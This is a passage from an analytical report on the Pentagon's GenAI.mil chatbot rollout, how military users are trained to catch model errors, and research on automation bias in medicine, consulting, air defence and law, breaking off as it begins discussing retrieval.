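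Anthropic drew a narrower line in its dispute with the Pentagon. In a statement in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, those that select and attack targets with no person involved. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence one day. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable. (Anthropic's other condition, on mass surveillance, concerned civil liberties more than reliability.)

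A model's maker has seen it fail in many more ways than a customer has, so the maker's warning deserves weight, as an engine manufacturer's would if it refused to certify an engine for a certain aircraft. But Anthropic does not know the whole weapon. A model with a high error rate might be acceptable in a system that can only fire at incoming missiles over open sea, and the Pentagon is better placed to test that. Anthropic's line also doesn't cover systems in which a person approves the output, such as the Maven Smart System, where Claude was already in use. If Khlaaf is right about approval, a false statement there can still lead to a strike.

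The Pentagon refused to let a supplier set limits on use and insisted on contracts that allow any lawful use, though its spokesman said it did not want to build autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It argues that elected governments and military commanders, who answer for the use of force, should set the limits, and that they cannot negotiate exceptions with a company in the middle of a crisis. This is a serious argument about who should decide, but it does not address whether a model is reliable enough for a particular use. For example, using a chatbot to identify a ship's cargo may be lawful even if the chatbot is too unreliable for the task.

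Supporters of broad use have a better answer on reliability: compare the model with the staff who would otherwise do the work. Tired and hurried people misread manifests too. If human planners really produce viable plans only 48% of the time on unfamiliar problems, keeping a better tool from them also does harm, possibly including deaths. Cummings and Khlaaf describe the errors that come with AI, but excluding AI from a task is justified only if people would do better without it, or if the errors it adds are worse in kind.

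A model's errors may well be worse in kind than a human analyst's, because staff who consult the same model can all repeat one mistake. A commander can also ask an analyst where a claim came from and notice hesitation in the reply, while a model's explanation can raise confidence without indicating whether the answer is accurate.

DASH-3 doesn't show whether an experienced analyst should ask a chatbot about a ship's manifest. A fairer test would compare equally experienced staff doing familiar work with the same time and sources, some using a model and some not.

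## What are military users taught and told?

Two retired generals, Jack Shanahan and Michael Groen, called for user training in 2023, before GenAI.mil existed. Each had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the CDAO later absorbed. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT*, they advised the department to start experimenting soon, with caution and careful training for users, but to rely on generative AI only if someone fixed the hallucination problem.

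Shanahan and Groen had seen ChatGPT hallucinate in their own biographies. It correctly identified Shanahan as a retired Air Force officer and a former head of the centre, but wrongly described him as a fighter pilot, a graduate of the Air Force Academy and an adviser to the AI company DeepMind. Shanahan called hallucination "a showstopper for intelligence" and thought the best early uses were in personnel, budgeting and logistics. He wanted to give users the tools, set boundaries on their use, and then concentrate on education, training and users' feedback. Groen was more cautious and preferred to get narrower, better-understood kinds of AI working first.

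The Pentagon has since given nearly everyone access. It is harder to establish how much of the rest came with it.

### The launch in December 2025

Many staff first learned of GenAI.mil from a pop-up on their computers with the line "I want YOU to use AI". In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), a senior Army official recalled colleagues wondering whether they had been hacked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth settled that question in a memo, telling staff that AI should be "in your battle rhythm every single day" (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*).

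According to Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, the site had a green banner about what users may and may not share, and a reminder to double-check everything the tool provides. Beginners could follow a link to online training.

A stronger warning is hard to trace. Alleyne (2025), in *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*, wrote that Hegseth had directed all personnel to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". A forum user posted a machine-read copy of his memo, the War Department's *Harness Artificial Intelligence Now with GenAI* (2025), and those words are not in it. The copy also lacks a line that another outlet quoted from Hegseth, about out-thinking any adversary, so he may have sent more than one message. Still, there is much better evidence that he ordered staff to use the tool every day than that he ordered them to distrust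 it.

Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) reports that an unnamed Pentagon source told the journalist Jessica Burbank that a list of dos and don'ts came with the rollout. One entry told staff not to use generative AI for decisions on attribution, targeting or threat evaluation "without human validation". The source feared that someone could meet this condition just by reading the output and agreeing with it. In a case like the ship episode, deciding whether a cargo is dangerous is arguably threat evaluation, but an analyst who rereads a chatbot's answer and finds it plausible may sincerely believe that this counts as validation.

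About a week after the launch, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had banned uploading personal data but had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit complained of "zero" training and decided not to use the platform until someone told him which tasks it was for. Yet CDAO had said in its launch statement that it was offering free training to every employee. Both accounts could be true if the training consisted of optional sessions that many people never heard about.

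One defence official said that Gemini drew by default on stored web pages as well as its own training, and that the average user would not know this could be turned off. The official considered the default "catastrophic for accuracy", while CDAO had presented the link to Google Search as a protection against hallucination. Which of them is right probably depends on the task, so users need to be told about the setting. An officer looking up a public fact may want the web pages, but one summarising an uploaded regulation may not want web content mixed in.

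### How many people take the training?

In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a conference that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was still a waiting list, DefenseScoop reported. He put the number of users at 1.5 million, which is about one sign-up for every 30 users. He did not say how many people had finished, and the count may leave out those who watched recorded lessons without enrolling.

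This would make little difference at the catch rates in the earlier invented example. Suppose training raises a user's catch rate from 70% to 85%, and one user in 30 has been trained. The average catch rate rises only to 70.5%, so 59 of 200 errors get past the users instead of 60. If the trained people were also the heaviest users and produced a third of all outputs, the average would be 75% and 50 errors would get past.

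By September the department was offering free live and recorded training, with separate lessons for Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Models fail in different ways, so separate lessons make sense if they cover those failures as well as each product's features. Lopez added that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". Asking a second model may expose a random guess, but it would not expose the surveyor's typing error in the bridge example, because every model would read the same 80 tonnes.

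The official announcements describe this training as available, not compulsory. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a briefing for technical staff from the Pentagon's standardization office, contradicts them. It states that all users must complete training on rules of behaviour, data security and identifying hallucinations. The briefing is weak evidence for such a requirement. Its last slide reproduces the prompt that Olness used to have an AI tool start the briefing, so the claim may have come from a model. The September announcement mentions no such requirement, and a Marine Corps order from January refers users only to "self-help" resources.

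### The Marine Corps course

*Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), a Marine Corps order issued in May, requires every Marine, active or reserve, officer or enlisted, to complete the course by 31 December 2026. The course takes about 45 minutes online and only has to be taken once. New Marines have 12 months after their entry-level training to complete it, and the order encourages civilian staff to take it too. Each Marine's training record shows completion, so units can see who has taken the course.

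The course introduces basic concepts and practical uses, emphasizes how AI can support decisions, and aims to build awareness rather than technical skill. Major Hector Infante, a spokesman for the command responsible for training, said in Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026) that experts discuss policy and military applications in interview-style segments, and that the course includes "responsible use considerations". The course also has a practical exercise, which students can do on GenAI.mil or with a commercial model on a personal device.

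The course may cover finding errors under responsible use, but neither the order nor Infante mentioned it. The order's stated goal is that Marines finish with "an intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools". "Risk-informed" implies some knowledge of what can go wrong, but a Marine can be keen to experiment and still unable to spot a wrong answer. Forty-five minutes is enough to show students an invented survey and a misread weight limit and have them find both, so the short length is not the main obstacle. More advanced courses, due in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, could go further.

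Officials have mostly presented training as a way to get more people to use the platform. Major Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said at a MeriTalk event in July that training "is really the key" to adoption, and he wanted staff to feel comfortable with the technology and understand how it works. CDAO designed its launch sessions to "build confidence". The Pentagon's GenAI.mil Task Force also exists to speed up adoption, and it has placed technical experts in operational units, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). These experts see a unit's real documents and could show staff where a model misreads them, which a general online course can't do, but they have less reason to spend time on this if their job is to increase use.

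Confidence helps someone like the Air Force leader who would not touch the tool, since avoiding it for routine paperwork also has drawbacks, but it harms users who already believe too much of what a model produces. Training that only makes people more comfortable should therefore reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

### The written rules

The Marine Corps order *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (January 2026) warns that generative AI may produce inaccurate, biased or incomplete information. It requires everyone to critically evaluate and verify any output from GenAI.mil before using it for official purposes, and it makes the user accountable for the resulting product.

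A month earlier, troops had asked DefenseScoop who would be to blame if a model put a mistake into a risk assessment for a rifle range and somebody got hurt. For Marines, this now puts the blame on the user. Accountability gives users a reason to check the model's work but doesn't make them better at finding mistakes. A corporal who has never run a range may read the assessment three times without noticing that a hazard is missing.

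The January order replaced the Marine Corps' message of October 2024 but still cites interim Pentagon guidance and Navy guidance from autumn 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. It also relies on guidance that the Marine Corps announced in February 2025 in *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which warned of "misleading, inaccurate, and ungrounded information". Marine Corps University's AI policy cites both that guidance and the AI strategy of January 2026, so the guidance stayed in use after the Pentagon adopted the new strategy.

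It is harder to tell whether anyone follows the duty to verify. Semper Admin's online guide to the January order, *MARADMIN 018/26* (2026), breaks the order into tasks. One is to brief everyone on the web address and the data rule, which a unit can do in a single meeting. Another is to confirm that Marines verify output before using it, which a supervisor could do only by seeing a record of what each Marine checked or by rechecking some of the work.

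A Department of Defense instruction on public affairs, in effect since July 2025, makes personnel responsible for their use of AI and requires someone to verify that official information is appropriate to release. This differs from checking accuracy, because a press officer could correctly decide that a statement reveals no secrets even though it contains a false number.

The January 2026 strategy, by contrast, created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Marine Corps' duty to verify comes from an order, not a statute, so the board might in principle be able to waive it. The board has little reason to do so, because the duty takes up users' time but doesn't delay any product. It would have more reason to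 waive a rule that staff must pass a course before they get access, because that would slow the rollout directly.

The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI was also understaffed. In February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised positions, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Oliverio (2026) reported the finding in October in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

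After the ship episode, officials said there was no common standard. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* also relays CNN's report that, according to a source who knows current policy, staff had few clear instructions for preventing AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians or causing friendly fire. The duty to verify a memo is therefore clearer, at least for Marines, than the rules for targeting, where an error could kill someone.

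### Using the tool, protecting data and finding errors

Only people with a military access card can open the lessons on GenAI.mil, so outsiders have to judge them from official descriptions. Those descriptions, the written instructions and Olness's briefing cover three topics in very different amounts of detail: how to use the tool, what data to enter and how to find errors.

| Instruction or course | How to use the tool | What data users may enter | How to find errors |
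|---|---|---|---|
| Notices on the GenAI.mil site | A link to online lessons | A banner about what users may share | A reminder to double-check |
| Hegseth's memo | Sample tasks and an order to start at once | Sensitive unclassified material | Nothing |
| Marine Corps order, January 2026 | A list of features | No personal, health or classified information | A duty to verify, but no method |
| Marine Corps course | Concepts, uses and a practical exercise | Not in the public description | Not in the public description |
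| Olness's briefing | Most of its 19 slides | One slide | One slide, with specific checks |

Very little of this material teaches people to find errors. The instruction to "verify any output" does not specify what to open, what to compare or when to stop. The rule on data is much easier to follow, because a clerk can see that a medical record must not go into the tool.

An instruction to check everything also leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is telling reliable output from unreliable output. A user who verified every sentence would not need this skill, but would lose much of the time the model had saved. Most users will check only some of the output, and a general warning doesn't help them choose which parts.

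Olness's briefing has the most practical advice. Users should follow the model's citations and search the original document by hand to check that the model has not left out context. They should compare summaries of data with the raw data or the underlying dashboard, and ask a colleague to review any analysis before it changes a standard or affects the evaluation of a contractor.

Olness also warns that a false correlation can be more dangerous than invented text. A model might attribute a part's failures to a military standard when the real cause was a problem in the supply chain. A reviewer who searched the standard would not catch this unsupported inference, because the model may have quoted the standard perfectly. The reviewer would have to know something about the supplier.

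The briefing tells users that retrieval restricts a model to answers "exclusively from the text" of the documents they upload. A reader who took this literally might skip the checks recommended a few slides later, even though the misread survey in the bridge example was also an uploaded document.

The Pentagon's announcements and the Marine Corps' orders do not state what share of errors trained users catch. The number of sign-ups does not show whether trained users find more errors than untrained ones. The Marine Corps' January order gives an email address for feedback, but users can report only the errors they notice, so their messages could not show how many they miss.

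The Marine Corps could measure this fairly easily, because it records who has taken its course. It could plant known errors in a set of model-written documents and give the same set to Marines who had finished the course and Marines who had not. People who take the course early may be keener or more careful than those who put it off, so the service would do better to choose at random who takes it first. It could still do this after the December deadline, with new Marines who have a year to complete the course.

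## Does teaching users about model limits reduce errors?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether teaching Marines or other military users about model limits reduces their errors. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers in Pakistan gave physicians faulty advice from a model. The physicians had already taken a course on language models that was about 27 times as long as the Marine Corps course.

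### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

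The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two equal groups. One group could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

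Three reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

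These averages understate the effect of a faulty recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the second group's score on the faulty ones was

2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7%

The same calculation for the first-choice diagnosis also gives about 62% on the faulty cases, compared with 90.5% for physicians who received sound advice. The true figure would be higher if physicians who noticed one error also began rejecting good advice, because that would have lowered their score on the sound cases.

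Trained physicians still made many errors when the model did. But the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Without the course, they might still have scored 62% on the faulty cases, or they might have scored 40%. Testing the course would require giving the same faulty advice to physicians who had not taken the course.

A second trial from the same research programme measured the effect of having a model, not the effect of training. According to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all the participants had taken AI literacy training, and the researchers varied only who could use a model. Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with a model scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%, a gap of 27.5 points after adjustment. Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*,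 a summary of a talk about the programme, mistakenly credits "a structured AI literacy intervention" with this gain in diagnostic accuracy.

In that trial, the model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. The physicians must have rejected some correct answers or never asked for them. So the trained physicians were prone to rely on the model too little in that trial and too much in the other.

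Some indirect evidence suggests that the course did help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that in an earlier randomised study, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The contrast with the large gain in Pakistan may mean that training helps people benefit from a model's correct answers. The difference may also come from the physicians themselves, since these were separate experiments.

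Qazi's summary also wrongly presents the 14-point loss in the faulty-advice trial as a comparison with unassisted physicians. The comparison group had ChatGPT without planted errors, which affects what the trial means for a commander. Unassisted physicians in the other trial scored only 42.6%, far below the estimated 62% on faulty cases. This comparison is rough, because the two groups of physicians were different and a recommendation with a planted error may still have contained useful material. But it suggests that people may do better on a hard task with an unreliable model than with none, even though they miss many of its errors.

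Later work by the programme confirms that the training left room for improvement. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Those who also saw cues about the reliability of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. The study tested a change to the interface, so it is not evidence for or against a training course.

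A more recent study, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), describes an exercise in which 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits and then worked through a case with a chatbot. As in the faulty-advice trial, all the participants received the training, so comparing the students' answers before and after they used the chatbot can't show what effect the lecture had.

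### Does knowing the subject protect people?

The physicians' course taught them about models, but knowing their own field well might also help people resist bad advice. Automation bias was studied long before chatbots. *Black Box Warning* cites research on software that reads electrocardiograms, in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the software's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. One patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result.

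*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more direct test of the effect of experience, by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Right rating when the suggestion was right | Right rating when the suggestion was wrong |
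|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced readers did almost equally well when the suggestions were good. When the suggestions were bad, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

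The experiment does not show that a course in radiology would have the same effect as experience, which takes years to acquire and brings more than knowledge. It is evidence against treating an expert reviewer as a reliable final check. It also makes the veteran intelligence officials' worry about junior analysts more plausible, although the relevant factor in the experiment was experience of the work, not age or familiarity with AI.

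### The consultants who had a briefing

Training seems to have done harm in one experiment that compared people who had it with people who did not. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) divided 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) into three groups. One group used GPT-4, another used GPT-4 after receiving a short overview of how to use it, and the third worked without AI.

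The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank, reported that about 90% of participants did better on a creative task, developing new product ideas, when they used GPT-4. The researchers designed a second task that GPT-4 would do badly. Consultants had to recommend a course of action to a company, using financial data and notes from interviews. The financial data looked complete, but the right recommendation depended on details in the interviews.

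According to MIT Sloan, GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations on this task by 13 percentage points among consultants given only the model, and by 24 points among those also given the overview. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the lead author, said people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the model.

The researchers assigned the overview at random, so the extra 11 points are evidence about the effect of the training itself. One explanation is that the overview made people better at getting answers from GPT-4, and therefore more willing to use them. Like the overview, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil lessons concentrate on how to use the tool, according to public descriptions. But the experiment had only one such task and one short overview, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result doesn't show that training in general makes people worse at catching errors.

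Warnings did not help either. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) quotes BCG's analysts, who wrote that even participants warned that the tool might give wrong answers "did not challenge its output". A consultant could remember the warning and still find nothing suspicious in a recommendation that fitted all the figures in the spreadsheet, so forgetting was probably not the cause.

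### Short lessons on how models work

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) tested lessons more carefully. Members of the public made predictions with a model's help. Some cases differed from the model's training data, so its advice on them was poor. The researchers randomly varied whether people got a tutorial, whether it was interactive, and whether it covered machine learning in general or the model they were about to use.

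The interactive tutorial on the particular model led people who were already good at the task to rely on the model less when they could do better themselves. No form of tutorial affected the reliance of people who were bad at the task. This makes sense because users can learn to be suspicious of unusual cases, but they still have to recognise one and then find a better answer. A clerk who has never seen a load rating could learn that a model is weak on minor bridges and still be unable to tell that 60 tonnes was too high.

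Chiang and Yin's model made predictions from data rather than writing text, so the same tutorial might not work for a chatbot, whose users also have to deal with fluent explanations. Still, the specific lesson did better, which is a point in favour of GenAI.mil's separate lessons for each model.

Similarly, other experiments had mixed results because a lesson can move people in the wrong direction if it ignores where they started. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used a tutorial to correct people's views of their own ability at a reasoning task. On average, the tutorial did not significantly change how participants relied on an AI system, but this concealed opposite effects. People who had overrated themselves, and had therefore ignored too much good advice, relied on the system more appropriately afterwards, while people who had underrated themselves did worse. A course that gives every student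 the same message could also help some and harm others without the average showing it.

Practice at finding an AI system's faults doesn't always teach people to spot them. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether participants would learn when to trust a system by examining its mistakes in an exercise like debugging software. The exercise made them more doubtful of the system in general, rather than better at judging when it was right. They relied on it less afterwards, even when it was correct, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early.

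*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that tutorials helped people tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, which people normally do badly. The tutorials used examples and guidelines to teach word patterns that a simple program had learned to associate with fakes. Participants who took one did better than those who had none, even without the program's help during the test. But they learned more about fake reviews than about the limits of AI. The closest military equivalent might be teaching an analyst which industrial goods have ordinary uses as well as nuclear ones. That could help the analyst judge a claim about a ship's cargo, whether it came from a chatbot or a colleague.

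### Pay, feedback and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran experiments that show what happens when people have a stronger reason to check an AI's answers. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They gave people seven puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In a familiar puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

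Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer gave that answer themselves about 80% of the time.

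Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Users who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

The third experiment, with 450 people, also tested a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others received neither the rewards nor the feedback.

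| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the assistant's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected the assistant's answer when it was right | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the puzzle when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved a puzzle with no assistant available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

(The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the assistant.)

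The first two rows show the most encouraging result in this literature, because people rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones. A warning that only made people more suspicious would have led them to reject more of both. Their score on the discrimination measure used earlier, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.54 to 0.67.

The remaining rows show that even with pay and feedback, people followed most of the wrong answers they received. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles with a faulty assistant and 64.2% when they had to work alone, a gap of about 19 points. Without pay and feedback, the gap was about 12 points. Pay and feedback therefore made people better at the puzzles, but much of this improvement disappeared when the assistant was wrong. The figures for working alone rest on one puzzle per person, so the difference between the two gaps is uncertain.

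Shaw and Nave combined pay and feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two worked. This matters because an armed force could easily add feedback to a training exercise, but paying a sergeant 20 cents for each correct sentence would be impractical. The force also can't provide immediate feedback in real work, because if somebody already knew the right answer, the sergeant wouldn't need to ask a model.

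The researchers also did not test whether the improvement lasted. Participants received feedback throughout the experiment, so their later answers did not show what they would do a week later without it. The experiment therefore tested working conditions more than training. The assistant was also wrong far more often in both experimental conditions than a useful office tool would be, which gave participants many chances to learn to doubt it.

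Military users would often have less time than the participants in the third experiment. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, the share of puzzles solved when the assistant was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1% under the time limit. An analyst with three minutes to find an intercept has a harder job than these participants, whose puzzles each take a minute's thought to check and require no documents.

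Across the experiments, people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But the researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so using the assistant may have increased people's trust, rather than trust leading them to follow its answers. The correlation is therefore not clear evidence against courses that aim to build confidence.

### A little knowledge of AI

The main defence experiment on AI knowledge gives another reason to be careful with short introductory courses. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

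People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability.

If training moves people along this curve, a 45-minute course on basic concepts could take a Marine from too little trust to too much. The evidence for this is indirect, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew rather than teaching them. People with a lot of AI experience probably also differ from others in education and occupation, which may explain some of the result. The participants were members of the public, with no unit, no commander and no responsibility for what happened to the aircraft. The experiment is a good reason to test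 a short course before giving it to everyone, but it does not show that such courses backfire.

### Patriot and Aegis

Armed forces have used other kinds of automation for decades, including weapons that can select and engage targets on their own. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can operate with a high degree of automation, but the services developed different habits in using them.

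During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The crews had learned what they were taught, and that was part of the problem. Trusting the software made sense during a barrage of incoming missiles but was dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

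The Navy put more weight on human control and on crews' understanding of the system. CSET's comparison supports the view that an organisation's doctrine and training can reduce or worsen automation bias, even when the technology is similar. But it covers only two cases. A ship and a land battery face different threats and air traffic, and the two approaches were not assigned at random.

Human control can fail too. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. More trust in the system's data would have helped. Training, whether for Aegis or for a chatbot, therefore can't simply aim to make people trust the system less.

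### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts provide the longest public record of professionals who keep submitting hallucinations despite warnings. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The story received worldwide coverage, and in 2024 the American Bar Association issued formal guidance on lawyers' duty to check such output. Judges in many places have imposed penalties since.

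Courts have continued to receive filings that rely on hallucinated material. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It passed 500 cases before the end of 2025 and kept growing.

The number is striking because an invented case is one of the easiest hallucinations to catch. As with the made-up bridge survey, a search shows that it does not exist, and lawyers have both the means and a professional duty to search. Even a warning backed by a fine does not make everybody check. However, some of the people in the database represented themselves and may never have heard the warnings.

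But the database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Suppose lawyers prepare 10,000 such filings in one year and courts find invented citations in 100 of them. The next year, they prepare 60,000 and courts find invented citations in 300. The number of cases has tripled, but the error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, so the warnings may have worked fairly well.

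The number of recorded cases also depends on how hard people look. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to check citations, so they may find a larger share of the invented ones than they did in 2023. Other errors remain undetected, especially when a filing cites a real case but misstates what it decided. The record also doesn't include which lawyers had training, so it can't be used to compare those who did with those who didn't.

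If the Pentagon only counted reported mistakes, it would struggle to tell whether its courses reduce errors. It would also need to know how many outputs people used and have someone recheck a random sample of them.

### Facts, warnings or practice?

The evidence that warnings alone reduce errors is poor. The consultants who were warned did not challenge GPT-4, and several years of warnings have not stopped lawyers from making these errors. Warnings are still worth keeping because they take little effort and may stop someone who has never heard of hallucination from mistaking a chatbot for a search engine, but they shouldn't count as a safeguard with a known effect.

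Teaching users facts about models has somewhat better support, provided that the facts concern the particular model they use and they already know the subject. Chiang and Yin's tutorial worked under those conditions. This favours short lessons within each unit, using its own documents, over a single general course. For example, an instructor could show logistics officers where Gemini misreads load tables, so that they know which errors to check for. Instructors will need to revise the lesson when the model changes.

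The best argument is for repeated practice on planted errors, with feedback, though there is still no direct proof that it works. Some of the support comes from research on visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If checking a model's text works the same way, trials that plant errors in half of the answers will overestimate the share of errors people catch at work, where errors are less common.

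A follow-up study, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007), gave people short breaks to practise on images where targets were common and they received full feedback. They then stayed alert when they returned to images where targets were rare and they received no feedback. A military course would need to have the same effect. However, people in these experiments had missed targets mostly because they had become too reluctant to report them. Practice made them more willing to report a target but no better at spotting one. Similar training might get a tired reviewer to open the source again without making an unsupported inference any easier to recognise.

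Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. A headquarters could plant errors in practice documents in the same way, as long as nobody could mistake those documents for real ones.

If all the planted errors in an exercise are invented documents, staff will learn to check that documents exist but will still miss a misread table or an unsupported claim about what a cargo is for. Exercises should also include many correct outputs and mark people down for rejecting them. Otherwise staff could learn only to distrust the tool, as in *To Err Is AI!*.

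Testing such a course would not take many people. With one planted error per person, a test with about 120 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 85%, as in the earlier example, at the usual significance level. Fewer people would be enough if each checked several documents. The Marine Corps takes in far more new Marines every month than the test would need.

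## How far do retrieval and automatic checking cut errors?

Even trained users accept many of a model's wrong answers, so it would help if fewer reached them. Engineers can have the model base its answers on better material, or have software check the answers and withhold doubtful ones.

### From the question to the citation

Suppose an analyst asks a grounded system whether a bridge will carry a 35-tonne tracked vehicle. The system can fail when it searches a collection of documents, selects passages from the results, drafts an answer from those passages or adds citations.

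Search software usually ranks documents by how closely their text resembles the question, so a question about one bridge may bring up a survey of another with a similar name. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool found a real case called *Luther v. Locke* and presented it as one of his opinions.

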